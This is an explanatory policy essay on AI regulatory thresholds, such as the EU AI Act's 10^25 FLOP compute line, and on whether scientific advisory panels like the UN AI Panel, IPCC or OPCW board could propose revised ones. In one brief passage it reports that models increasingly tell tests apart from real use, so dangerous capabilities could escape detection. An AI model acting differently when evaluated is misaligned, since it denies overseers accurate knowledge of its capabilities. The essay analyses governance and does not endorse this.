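# Scientific advisory panels as proposers of revised AI thresholds

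## What an AI threshold is and who can change it

An AI threshold is a stated line above which a rule, duty or ban applies to an AI system. Lawmakers set thresholds to identify the few AI systems that need special oversight, since most need little or none. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and several of the companies that train the most capable models have written their own. Each threshold reflects a judgement about the technology at the time it was written. AI has changed quickly since then, so thresholds go out of date and someone has to propose new ones. A scientific advisory panel, a group of experts who assess evidence for governments, could do this. Such panels already work on chemical weapons, climate change and, more recently, AI.

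### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations, usually called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. The best-known example is the AI Act's figure of 10^25. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this figure has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

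A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. But reaching the threshold creates only a presumption, and a company can argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties lapse; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU scientific panel, a group of experts who have supported enforcement of the Act since June 2026.

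A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. The usual example is the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop such weapons. Whoever writes a capability threshold therefore has to decide both which capability matters and whether the threshold applies when the danger has been demonstrated or when it cannot be ruled out. Usage of the term varies. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and reserve the term "red line" for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

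A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites this example in its account of a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some participants doubted that anyone could yet set a comparable figure for AI, because there are few past incidents and a general-purpose system can cause harm in many different ways. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began to discuss thresholds.

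Of the three, a risk threshold comes closest to what people care about, which is how much harm they might suffer and how likely it is, but it is the hardest to measure. A compute threshold is the easiest to measure but is the least directly related to that harm.

### Why regulators count operations

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summary, the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, so the operation count is a stand-in for capability. The Act's own recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Models that took more computation to train tend to score better on tests, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives this link as one reason why regulators increasingly use compute thresholds. A developer can also work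 out the figure before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Outsiders can in principle check the figure, and a number leaves less room for argument than a description.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, has in effect tested how well training computation approximates capability. Many developers do not publish their training computation, so Epoch AI estimated some of the missing figures from test scores. When it tried the method on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The link between computation and capability is therefore real, but loose enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI also had to exclude reasoning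 models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and may get more capability from the same amount of training.

### What a line means when parties give something up

Under the AI Act, a company that crosses a threshold takes on duties but can continue its work. In an agreement whose parties promise to forgo some systems altogether, the threshold would define which systems those are. The closest existing text to such an agreement is a set of red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Schuett and colleagues reproduce these red lines. One is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Another is that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

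Suppose a group of states agreed to train no model with more than 10^27 operations. How much they had given up would depend on how capable a model that much computation can produce, which changes as methods improve. If developers learned to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, the parties could build the systems they had meant to forgo and still comply. Lowering the limit to 10^26 would restore the original promise, but a state that had lawfully trained a model at 5 × 10^26 would see this as a new concession, and probably an unfair one. Keeping the limit at 10^27 would also change the bargain in practice, without the parties voting on it. Who may propose a revision is therefore a more delicate question here than in ordinary regulation.

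### Two ways a line goes stale

A compute threshold can come to cover models that no longer worry anyone. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold of 10^25 training operations was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, and that the models in this class may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. GPT-4 was the leading model when it came out in 2023, and Epoch estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. All of them now trail the leading models by a wide margin. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the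 end of 2028. Epoch concludes that regulators who rely on compute must either cope with a very large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

The EU has been slow to do the latter. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's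 amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

A compute threshold can also miss smaller models that have become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One is fine-tuning for particular tasks, which the AI Act's count includes. Another is letting the model use more computation while it works out an answer, which the Act leaves out because it counts only computation used to enhance a model before its release. Epoch infers from their size that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below the 10^25 threshold. Even if these three models aren't dangerous, a developer could make a dangerous one the same way. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a partial remedy, because it works one model at a time and only after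 somebody has noticed the model.

Raising a compute threshold exempts more harmless models but also more small, capable ones, and lowering it captures more of both. One respondent to an OECD consultation warned that a compute threshold set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

Capability thresholds also become outdated, though less visibly. A capability that is alarming this year may matter less once defences exist. The tests can also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

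### Which thresholds people favour

That consultation was one of two parts of the fullest study of opinion on the subject, which Schuett and colleagues carried out with the OECD in 2024. It was open to anyone and drew 45 participants. For the other part, a survey, they invited 379 experts, of whom 166 rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts agreed that there should be capability thresholds (an average of 1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). They were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28), and the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training computation divided them more than any other in the survey. They agreed much more strongly (1.20) that computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Using computation to pick out systems for closer examination averaged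 0.68. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this use (−0.17), while the rest favoured it (0.79).

The consultation had similar results. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds, three thought them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. Fourteen complained that compute thresholds quickly go out of date.

The results call for some caution because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The experts also agreed strongly (1.47) that thresholds should be "future-proof", which in the survey meant frequently updated, but some respondents may have taken it to mean nearly the opposite, a line that would never need updating.

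The answers were clearer on who should set thresholds. The experts opposed leaving it to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

### Assessing, proposing, deciding, enacting

Setting a threshold involves four jobs that different people can hold: assessing the evidence, proposing a change, deciding on it, and bringing the decision into force.

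In the EU, assessing the evidence on a threshold is separate from proposing a change or deciding on one. Epoch and others have assessed the evidence by counting models and forecasting how many more will come. France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold, but this is weaker than a right to propose, which is a formal power to put a change before the decision-makers, who must then consider it. The EU scientific panel can issue alerts, but under Article 51 these lead to the designation of a particular model, not to a change in the threshold. The Commission decides on changes through a delegated act, a legal instrument for amending parts of a law without reopening the whole. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

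Developers, by contrast, do all four jobs for their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds.

A body that assesses evidence well may have no right to propose a revised threshold. Evidence also cannot fully settle where a threshold should be, because deciding how safe is safe enough is partly a matter of values. Scientists can still say "if the aim is X, the threshold has to be about Y" and leave governments to choose the aim.

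### Four scientific bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Its Scientific Advisory Board advises the organisation's Director-General. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page lists documents from the report of the board's first session in October 1998 to a March 2026 report by its working group on AI, including the Director-General's formal responses to many of the board's reports.

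The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research on climate change for its member governments.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (United Nations). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write for the UN's member states. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The UN Panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

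The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came first, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute under Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel. They write for policymakers but make no specific policy recommendations.

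Two of these bodies have spent decades advising governments on science that keeps changing, and the other two focus on AI. Which of the four could propose a new AI threshold, and what would that body need?

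## What each body's mandate allows it to say

A mandate is the text that sets a body's tasks and their limits. The four mandates differ most on recommendations, which the OPCW's board may make and the other three bodies do not. The UN Panel's mandate does not mention thresholds, so what the Panel could say about one depends partly on interpretation.

### The OPCW's board

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, to direct the Director-General to set up a board so that he can give specialised scientific advice (Article VIII, paragraph 21(h)). The conference did this in 1997. The Director-General organises the board and may form temporary working groups to give recommendations on specific issues (paragraph 45). The board therefore advises the Director-General, who in turn advises the states. Its members may communicate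 formally with states only through the OPCW's secretariat.

The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), which the states adopted in 1997 and amended in 2004, allows the board to advise on changes to the schedules "originated by States Parties". The board cannot start such a change itself, because the Convention leaves that step to states. It can give broader advice when the Conference reviews how the Convention is working, about every five years, because the Conference can then direct it to "provide advice and make recommendations".

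The board has used this power freely. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) recommended that states consider reviewing the schedules, a quarter of a century after negotiators had finalised them, to see whether to add, remove or move any chemicals. It also advised that states may need to review the production quantities above which factories must make declarations or are subject to inspection, because more factories are making chemicals by biological processes, but neither recommendation contained a new figure.

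The board went further in interpreting the treaty's wording, recommending that "produced by synthesis" cover any process designed to form a chemical. This reading would bring biological manufacturing under the declaration rules without an amendment. The board had given the same advice before, which suggests that its recommendations have little binding force.

### The climate panel and the Safety Report

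The IPCC (1998) adopted principles under which its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" but may deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies. This lets the IPCC tell governments what it would take to reach a target they have chosen, as long as it does not choose the target for them.

The IPCC's neutrality rule protected weaker states as well as science. The panel was less neutral at first. Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that one of its working groups debated policy alternatives during the first assessment, between 1988 and 1990. Several developing countries were unhappy with this, because experts from richer countries outnumbered theirs and they did not want such a body to become the main place where climate policy was designed. Governments set up a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the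 IPCC came to describe itself more firmly as scientific.

The Safety Report follows the same model. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* names the IPCC as its inspiration and traces its mandate to a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN at the Bletchley summit. Its task is to synthesise the evidence on the safety of general-purpose AI, and it makes no "specific policy recommendations", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Because this rules out only "specific" recommendations, the experts could probably write that a threshold needs another look, but hardly that it should move to a given number. Since the mandate came from a summit and not a treaty, the governments behind it could relax this rule fairly easily, but no government has a treaty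 duty to respond to the experts' findings.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN Panel has the more detailed mandate of the two AI bodies, set out in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one annual summary report, which must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, and thematic briefs on subjects it thinks necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created.

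The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) takes the words "existing research" to mean that the Panel does not produce original research. On that reading, the Panel could only report and weigh figures that others had published, not calculate a new threshold. One possible source is the Safety Report. The Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel had already relied on it for its first assessment.

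Some governments wanted the Panel to have a broader mandate. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which gathered ideas from consultations that January and February, proposed that the Panel assess capabilities, do horizon scanning and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. It also proposed letting the Global Dialogue suggest subjects for assessment. The resolution includes none of these proposals. The duty to give early warnings would have been the closest to a duty to report that a threshold was out of date. The Panel covers capabilities anyway, and its preliminary report has a section on how they are advancing faster than attempts to measure them.

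The resolution's preamble also confines the Panel to the non-military domain. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year, so member states could be reconsidering the mandate soon after the report comes out.

### How the Panel reads its own mandate

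The Panel explains in section 4.2 of its July 2026 report that it excludes military applications of AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain (United Nations). The resolution does not mention chemistry or biology, so the last exclusion is the Panel's own inference. The Panel keeps misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists in scope, but lists it among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

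Bengio applied the same distinction to cyberattacks when he briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Panel left out issues that are really about military use but included attacks by criminals and terrorists.

This would leave a gap in any threshold the Panel helped to revise. For example, whether a model crosses a capability threshold for help with biological weapons depends on whom it is helping. A terrorist group without a laboratory might get little from a model that could save a state's trained scientists months of work. The Panel could weigh the help to the terrorist group but not the help to the state, so it might support a more lenient threshold than the full evidence would justify.

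Although a compute threshold applies to a model whatever its use, part of the reason for choosing a strict number would be missing. The Panel also could not extend its findings to models that armed forces train for themselves. If a threshold exempted those models, a government could exceed it by moving the training to its defence ministry. This matters more for an agreement between states to forgo some systems than for a law such as the AI Act, which mainly governs companies. Each state in such an agreement would probably worry most about the others' military programmes.

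The OPCW's board could fill a small part of the gap. Its remit covers any science relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, including military uses, and it already has a working group on AI. A threshold for AI's ability to help with chemical weapons would arguably fall within that remit. A threshold for biological weapons mostly would not, although the board follows the areas where chemistry and biology overlap.

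Section 4.3 of the Panel's report, by contrast, suggests a wider role. There the Panel announces briefs on several subjects, including one on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, and says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. States could therefore ask for a brief on whether a threshold of 10^25 operations still identifies the most advanced models and, if not, what figure would. The Panel could also choose this subject itself, since the resolution lets it decide which briefs to write.

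Even if the Panel were given a new task, the resolution would still require it to avoid prescription and military questions unless the Assembly changed those terms. The resolution also contains no procedure for requests, so it is unclear whether a new task would need an Assembly vote or just a letter from one government. If a letter were enough, the Panel might receive conflicting requests from countries hoping to justify higher or lower thresholds.

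### Four strengths of statement

The resolution does not define "non-prescriptive", and the distinction between informing a decision and recommending one is too coarse for thresholds. A panel can describe the evidence, state that a threshold no longer serves its purpose, make a conditional finding, or recommend a number. The table applies each of these to the AI Act's threshold, using 10^26 as a placeholder figure.

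| Strength | Sample sentence | OPCW board | IPCC | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the evidence | "By mid-2025 at least 33 models had reached 10^25 operations." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saying the threshold no longer does its job | "The threshold of 10^25 no longer singles out the most advanced models, as the EU intended." | Yes | Yes, if governments have stated the job | Yes, if governments have stated the job | Yes, if governments have stated the job |
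| Making a conditional finding | "If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to be about 10^26." | Yes | Yes | Probably, if published research supports the figure | Probably |
| Recommending a number | "The EU should raise the threshold to 10^26." | Yes, when the states ask | No | No | No |

The entries for the OPCW's board and the IPCC refer to equivalent statements about chemicals and climate, because neither body has a mandate to assess training computation. The entries are also interpretations of general rules, and a government that disliked a finding could dispute some of those interpretations.

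A panel can treat whether a threshold still works as a factual question only if someone has defined the threshold's purpose. The European Commission has done this for the 10^25 threshold, so a panel can count models and compare the result with the stated purpose. Where lawmakers have left the purpose vague, the panel would have to supply one, and its finding would then include a policy choice. The UN Panel already makes judgements of this kind. In its preliminary report, it calls current AI governance instruments "insufficient" and finds that they rarely measure their real-world effects.

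A conditional finding contains a number, so it can look like a recommendation even though governments choose the aim. The risk is greatest if the panel offers only one aim, because readers will remember the number and forget the condition attached to it. A panel can reduce this risk by giving figures for several aims. It might find that 10^26 would cover only the most advanced models, that 10^25 would also cover many older ones, and that no compute threshold would reliably catch every model able to help a novice make a weapon. Governments could then see what they would give up with each choice.

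Even this kind of care does not always prevent a quarrel, as climate scientists have found. For the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001, they drew a diagram, soon known as "burning embers", that showed at what level of warming different impacts would set in. They meant it to help governments decide for themselves what counted as dangerous interference with the climate. According to Mahony, a reviewer for the US government objected that merely implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came far too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram too conservative about when dangerous impacts might begin. The scientists had recommended nothing, and they claimed less with their diagram than they would have with a conditional finding about a threshold.

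### Should panels recommend?

Many governments would like the Panel to make recommendations. At the June 2026 briefing, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, and asked whether the Panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". The Philippines asked for recommendations aimed at developing countries. These requests are reasonable, because the Panel itself finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments would have to negotiate over a threshold with countries that have that expertise, and they could rely on a number recommended by an independent body.

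But a conditional finding would already give these governments the technical analysis. They would still have to choose the aim, which they can do without computer scientists. If the Panel recommended a number, it would make this choice for everyone, which is close to what developing countries objected to in the early IPCC. The bloc is also divided. India associated itself with Uruguay's statement and then, speaking for itself, urged the Panel to avoid "policy prescription".

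Another argument for making recommendations is that scientific panels influence policy even when they don't mean to, so they may as well do it openly. Mahony gives the example of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which power stations burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide. The IPCC's fifth assessment included many scenarios that relied heavily on this unproven technology. It recommended none of them, but since 2015 governments have increasingly included the technology in their national plans. Mahony cites Beck and Oomen, who argue that the IPCC narrowed the policy options it was trying to map. An open recommendation would at least come with reasons that critics could attack.

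This is a fair criticism of the idea that neutrality can be complete, but it does not show that partial neutrality is worthless. By Mahony's own account, the IPCC has kept the boundary between science and policy stable enough that people still treat its reports as a gold standard. The example also suggests a different remedy, showing governments more routes.

The OPCW's board is the best evidence that letting scientists make recommendations can work. It has advised four successive review conferences, the fourth in 2018, and states have not taken that power away. However, those states had agreed to ban chemical weapons before the board first met, so its recommendations concern how to carry out an aim they all accept. No such agreement exists for advanced AI. If states reached one that clearly stated which systems they would forgo, the case for letting scientists recommend thresholds would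 be much stronger.

The main argument against letting a panel recommend thresholds is that it would lose its neutrality. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized" and would find it hard to stick to the evidence. Thresholds also need repeated revision, which creates a risk he did not mention. A panel that had recommended 10^26 might be slow to report, two years later, that 10^26 no longer worked.

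One reply is to have one group agree the findings and another recommend a number. Bengio expects a similar division, with the Global Dialogue combining the Panel's evidence with countries' values and preferences. But the Dialogue can hardly do this for a threshold, because under the resolution it meets for up to two days a year and produces a summary by its co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also hold consultations between governments, but only to agree "common understandings on priority areas". If the Panel may not propose a number and the Dialogue is not equipped to, no UN body is responsible for proposing one.

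Opponents of recommendations also fear political attack. The United States forced a recorded vote on the Panel's members in February 2026, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" and urged the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" AI. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". American companies build many of the most capable models, so the US government's rejection of a proposed threshold would probably matter more than any other government's.

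Restraint may have limited the number of the Panel's opponents, though it did not stop the United States from attacking a body that had published nothing and had no power to prescribe. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted for the members, and India stressed that states had adopted the Panel's terms by consensus and should stick to them. A panel with the power to recommend might have faced more than two votes against it. It would also have to survive the decision on whether to continue it.

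Individuals can go further than a panel does. At the launch of the preliminary report, António Guterres drew the political lesson himself and told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Secretary-General remarks AI Scientific Panel Preliminary Report launch*, 2026). In a personal message, the Panel's co-chairs called the magnitude of the risks "grossly underestimated", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. A co-chair could suggest a threshold in the same way, but the suggestion would carry less weight than an agreed finding, and critics would probably blame the whole Panel for it.

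Conditional findings look like the better choice for the UN Panel for now. They would give governments a number to work with and would probably require no change to the ban on prescription. Someone else would still have to propose the number as a threshold.

### Clauses a drafter would have to add

The present resolution would support such findings only weakly. A drafter who wanted the Panel to make them regularly would need to add several clauses:

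- A duty to review. The Panel would report, every year or when the evidence changed sharply, on whether each threshold that states had referred to it still did its job. This would restore some of the early-warning role that the negotiators dropped.
- A stated aim. States that referred a threshold to the Panel would have to explain what it was for. If they disagreed, they could submit several aims and get a figure for each.
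- Permission to make conditional findings. The text would confirm that a number tied to a government's stated aim is not a prescription, and would require a range and the main assumptions behind it. States that later wanted recommendations could borrow the OPCW's formula, under which the board makes them when the Conference directs it to. That would keep the decision in the states' hands.
- Permission to calculate. The Panel would need to do its own analysis where existing research gave no usable figure, and to ask developers for the data.
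- A clearer scope. General-purpose models that companies sell to the public would count as non-military, even if a soldier could misuse them. Where the Panel left out military evidence, it would have to explain how this might affect the number.
- A procedure for requests. The text would settle who may set the Panel a task and by when it must answer. The OPCW's Director-General already gives each temporary working group a specific issue and a time limit.
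- A rule on dissent. At a meeting in Madrid in April 2026, the Panel's members agreed that anyone who could not accept the report could have the disagreement stated at the end, so that no single member could block it. Nobody used this option for the preliminary report, but a dispute over a number would test it. The OPCW's board has a similar rule in writing: if it cannot reach consensus, its report reflects the minority view.
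- Someone who must reply. The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, but the resolution obliges nobody to answer. A named recipient would have to respond within a fixed time and, if that recipient had a right to propose, either put the revised threshold forward or explain why not.

States could give the Panel an aim and a deadline by setting it a task, as the Panel invites them to do in its report. Only the General Assembly can change the limits on original research, military questions and prescription, because they are in the resolution itself. The Assembly is first scheduled to consider the Panel's terms at its 82nd session.

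## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

A panel with a suitable mandate also needs members whom governments trust. A government that dislikes a proposed threshold will ask who worked it out, who chose them and who pays them. The four bodies choose their scientists in quite different ways.

| Body | Size | Who can put names forward | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW board | 25 members | Member states | The Director-General |
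| IPCC | 664 authors and review editors for the current assessment | Governments and observer organisations | The IPCC's bureaus |
| UN Panel | 40 members | Anyone, through an open call | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Safety Report | Over 30 writers | Governments, but only for an advisory panel | The chair |

### Who chooses

The OPCW's board depends most directly on states. Under its terms of reference, states nominate candidates and the Director-General appoints members from among them after consulting the states. Members serve for three years and at most two terms in a row. They may come from universities, chemical companies or even military organisations. Since every state can nominate and the regions must share the seats fairly, few states could complain that the board had shut them out. The weakness is that the Director-General chooses his own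 advisers. The first Director-General also helped develop the board's terms, according to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*.

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureaus, the elected bodies that lead the panel and its working groups, choose among them. For the seventh assessment they chose 664 of 3,771 nominees, the IPCC reports. *Order of scientific assessment* notes that governments also nominate scientists who help to plan each report before the call for authors goes out.

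An open call for the UN Panel in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality or affiliation. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 and China in UN negotiations on AI, recalls a dispute over this procedure. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel. Under the final resolution, the Secretary-General had to give governments' nominations "due consideration".

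Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair of the Safety Report appoints its writers and senior advisers. A separate advisory panel, made up of nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. Canada nominated its own chief science adviser, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of July 2025. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues names China among the nominating countries but not the United States.

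A chair who picks his own writers can work quickly and recruit the best specialists, but the credibility of any threshold they suggested would depend largely on his reputation. The UN Panel, by contrast, could say that 117 governments had voted to appoint its members, though that vote gave the Panel's opponents a chance to object before it had met.

### The American objection

When the UN General Assembly voted on the Panel in February 2026, the US delegate called it an overreach and objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the US government also would not cede authority to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and was concerned about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Tunisia and Ukraine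 abstained, and about 70 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

The UN's *FAQ* points out that the Panel is not a regulator, so the United States has ceded no authority to it.

The panel's safeguards against authoritarian influence are weaker. China has two of the 40 seats and Russia one, and every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a member whose career depends on a state institution may favor that state's interests without being told to. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said his role at a state-owned bank raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest".

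The United States has the better case on transparency. The UN published its criteria, and the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, but the *FAQ* does not explain how they narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. The UN could fix this by publishing a shortlist and the reasons for the final choice when it replaces the present members, whose terms end in February 2029. This would remove a complaint that other governments might come to share, though it would not win over a government that rejects any UN role in AI.

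### Rules on interests

The IPCC (2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. People have a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Merely holding a strong view is a bias, which the IPCC handles by putting people with different views on the same team.

IPCC authors declare their interests on a form before they start and update it every year. An author with a conflict can resolve it by, for example, selling an investment or staying out of the discussions it affects. Authors who cannot resolve a conflict may not take part, except that a standing committee may keep somebody whose contribution is unique if it publishes the conflict and its reasons. The forms stay confidential.

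The OPCW relies more on one official, its Director-General. Board members must immediately tell him about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to, and must also report such activities by colleagues. He informs the rest of the board and can ask the member to give up either the activity or the board's work.

The UN Panel's rules are less detailed. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires candidates and sitting members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but it does not assign anyone to review the disclosures or specify when a member must step aside. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the lack of published declarations from individual members. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable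 database, and call for a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. They stress that they have no evidence that the panel has been captured, meaning controlled by the interests it is supposed to assess.

The Safety Report publishes its contributors' names and affiliations, which show who employs them but not whether they own shares in a developer or advise one for a fee.

How a panel chooses members and handles conflicts of interest matters more for a threshold than for most scientific findings. A finding about sea levels affects whole industries over decades, but raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would immediately free particular companies from certain duties, and a panel member might own shares in one of them.

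### Whether to seat developers' employees

Six of the UN Panel's 40 members hold senior posts at companies that build or sell AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Neznamov of Sberbank. Savarese and Orús are also professors. Oweke counts four because he includes only large American technology companies. A broader count would also include academics who have co-founded businesses, such as Tuka Alhanai and Vukosi Marivate.

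António Guterres promised at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". Members serve in that capacity, but six of them still draw salaries from companies with a stake in AI. The resolution excludes UN employees but not employees of AI developers, and its limit of two members per affiliation doesn't cap the total number from the industry. The European Union (2025), by contrast, says that experts on its own scientific panel "should be independent from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, a test all six would probably fail.

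The best precedent for including industry experts comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on which of these chemicals they can do without. Many experts on the panel and its committees have come from companies that made or used the chemicals, because those companies knew which alternatives worked. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits much of the treaty's success to this arrangement. Companies had a reason to contribute honestly because their experts brought back solutions to the companies' own technical problems.

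The arrangement also had drawbacks. The treaty let countries keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, where farmers had no workable alternative, so growers had a financial stake in judgements about alternatives. Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the commercial interests of American strawberry growers came to outweigh protection of the ozone layer. In 2012 governments adopted new disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules for the panel.

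A manufacturer that stopped making one chemical could often sell a substitute, so a stricter limit could even bring it business, but an AI developer barred from training models above a threshold has no obvious substitute to sell. The developer might therefore press for a high threshold, or for a low one if the resulting duties would burden its smaller rivals more than itself.

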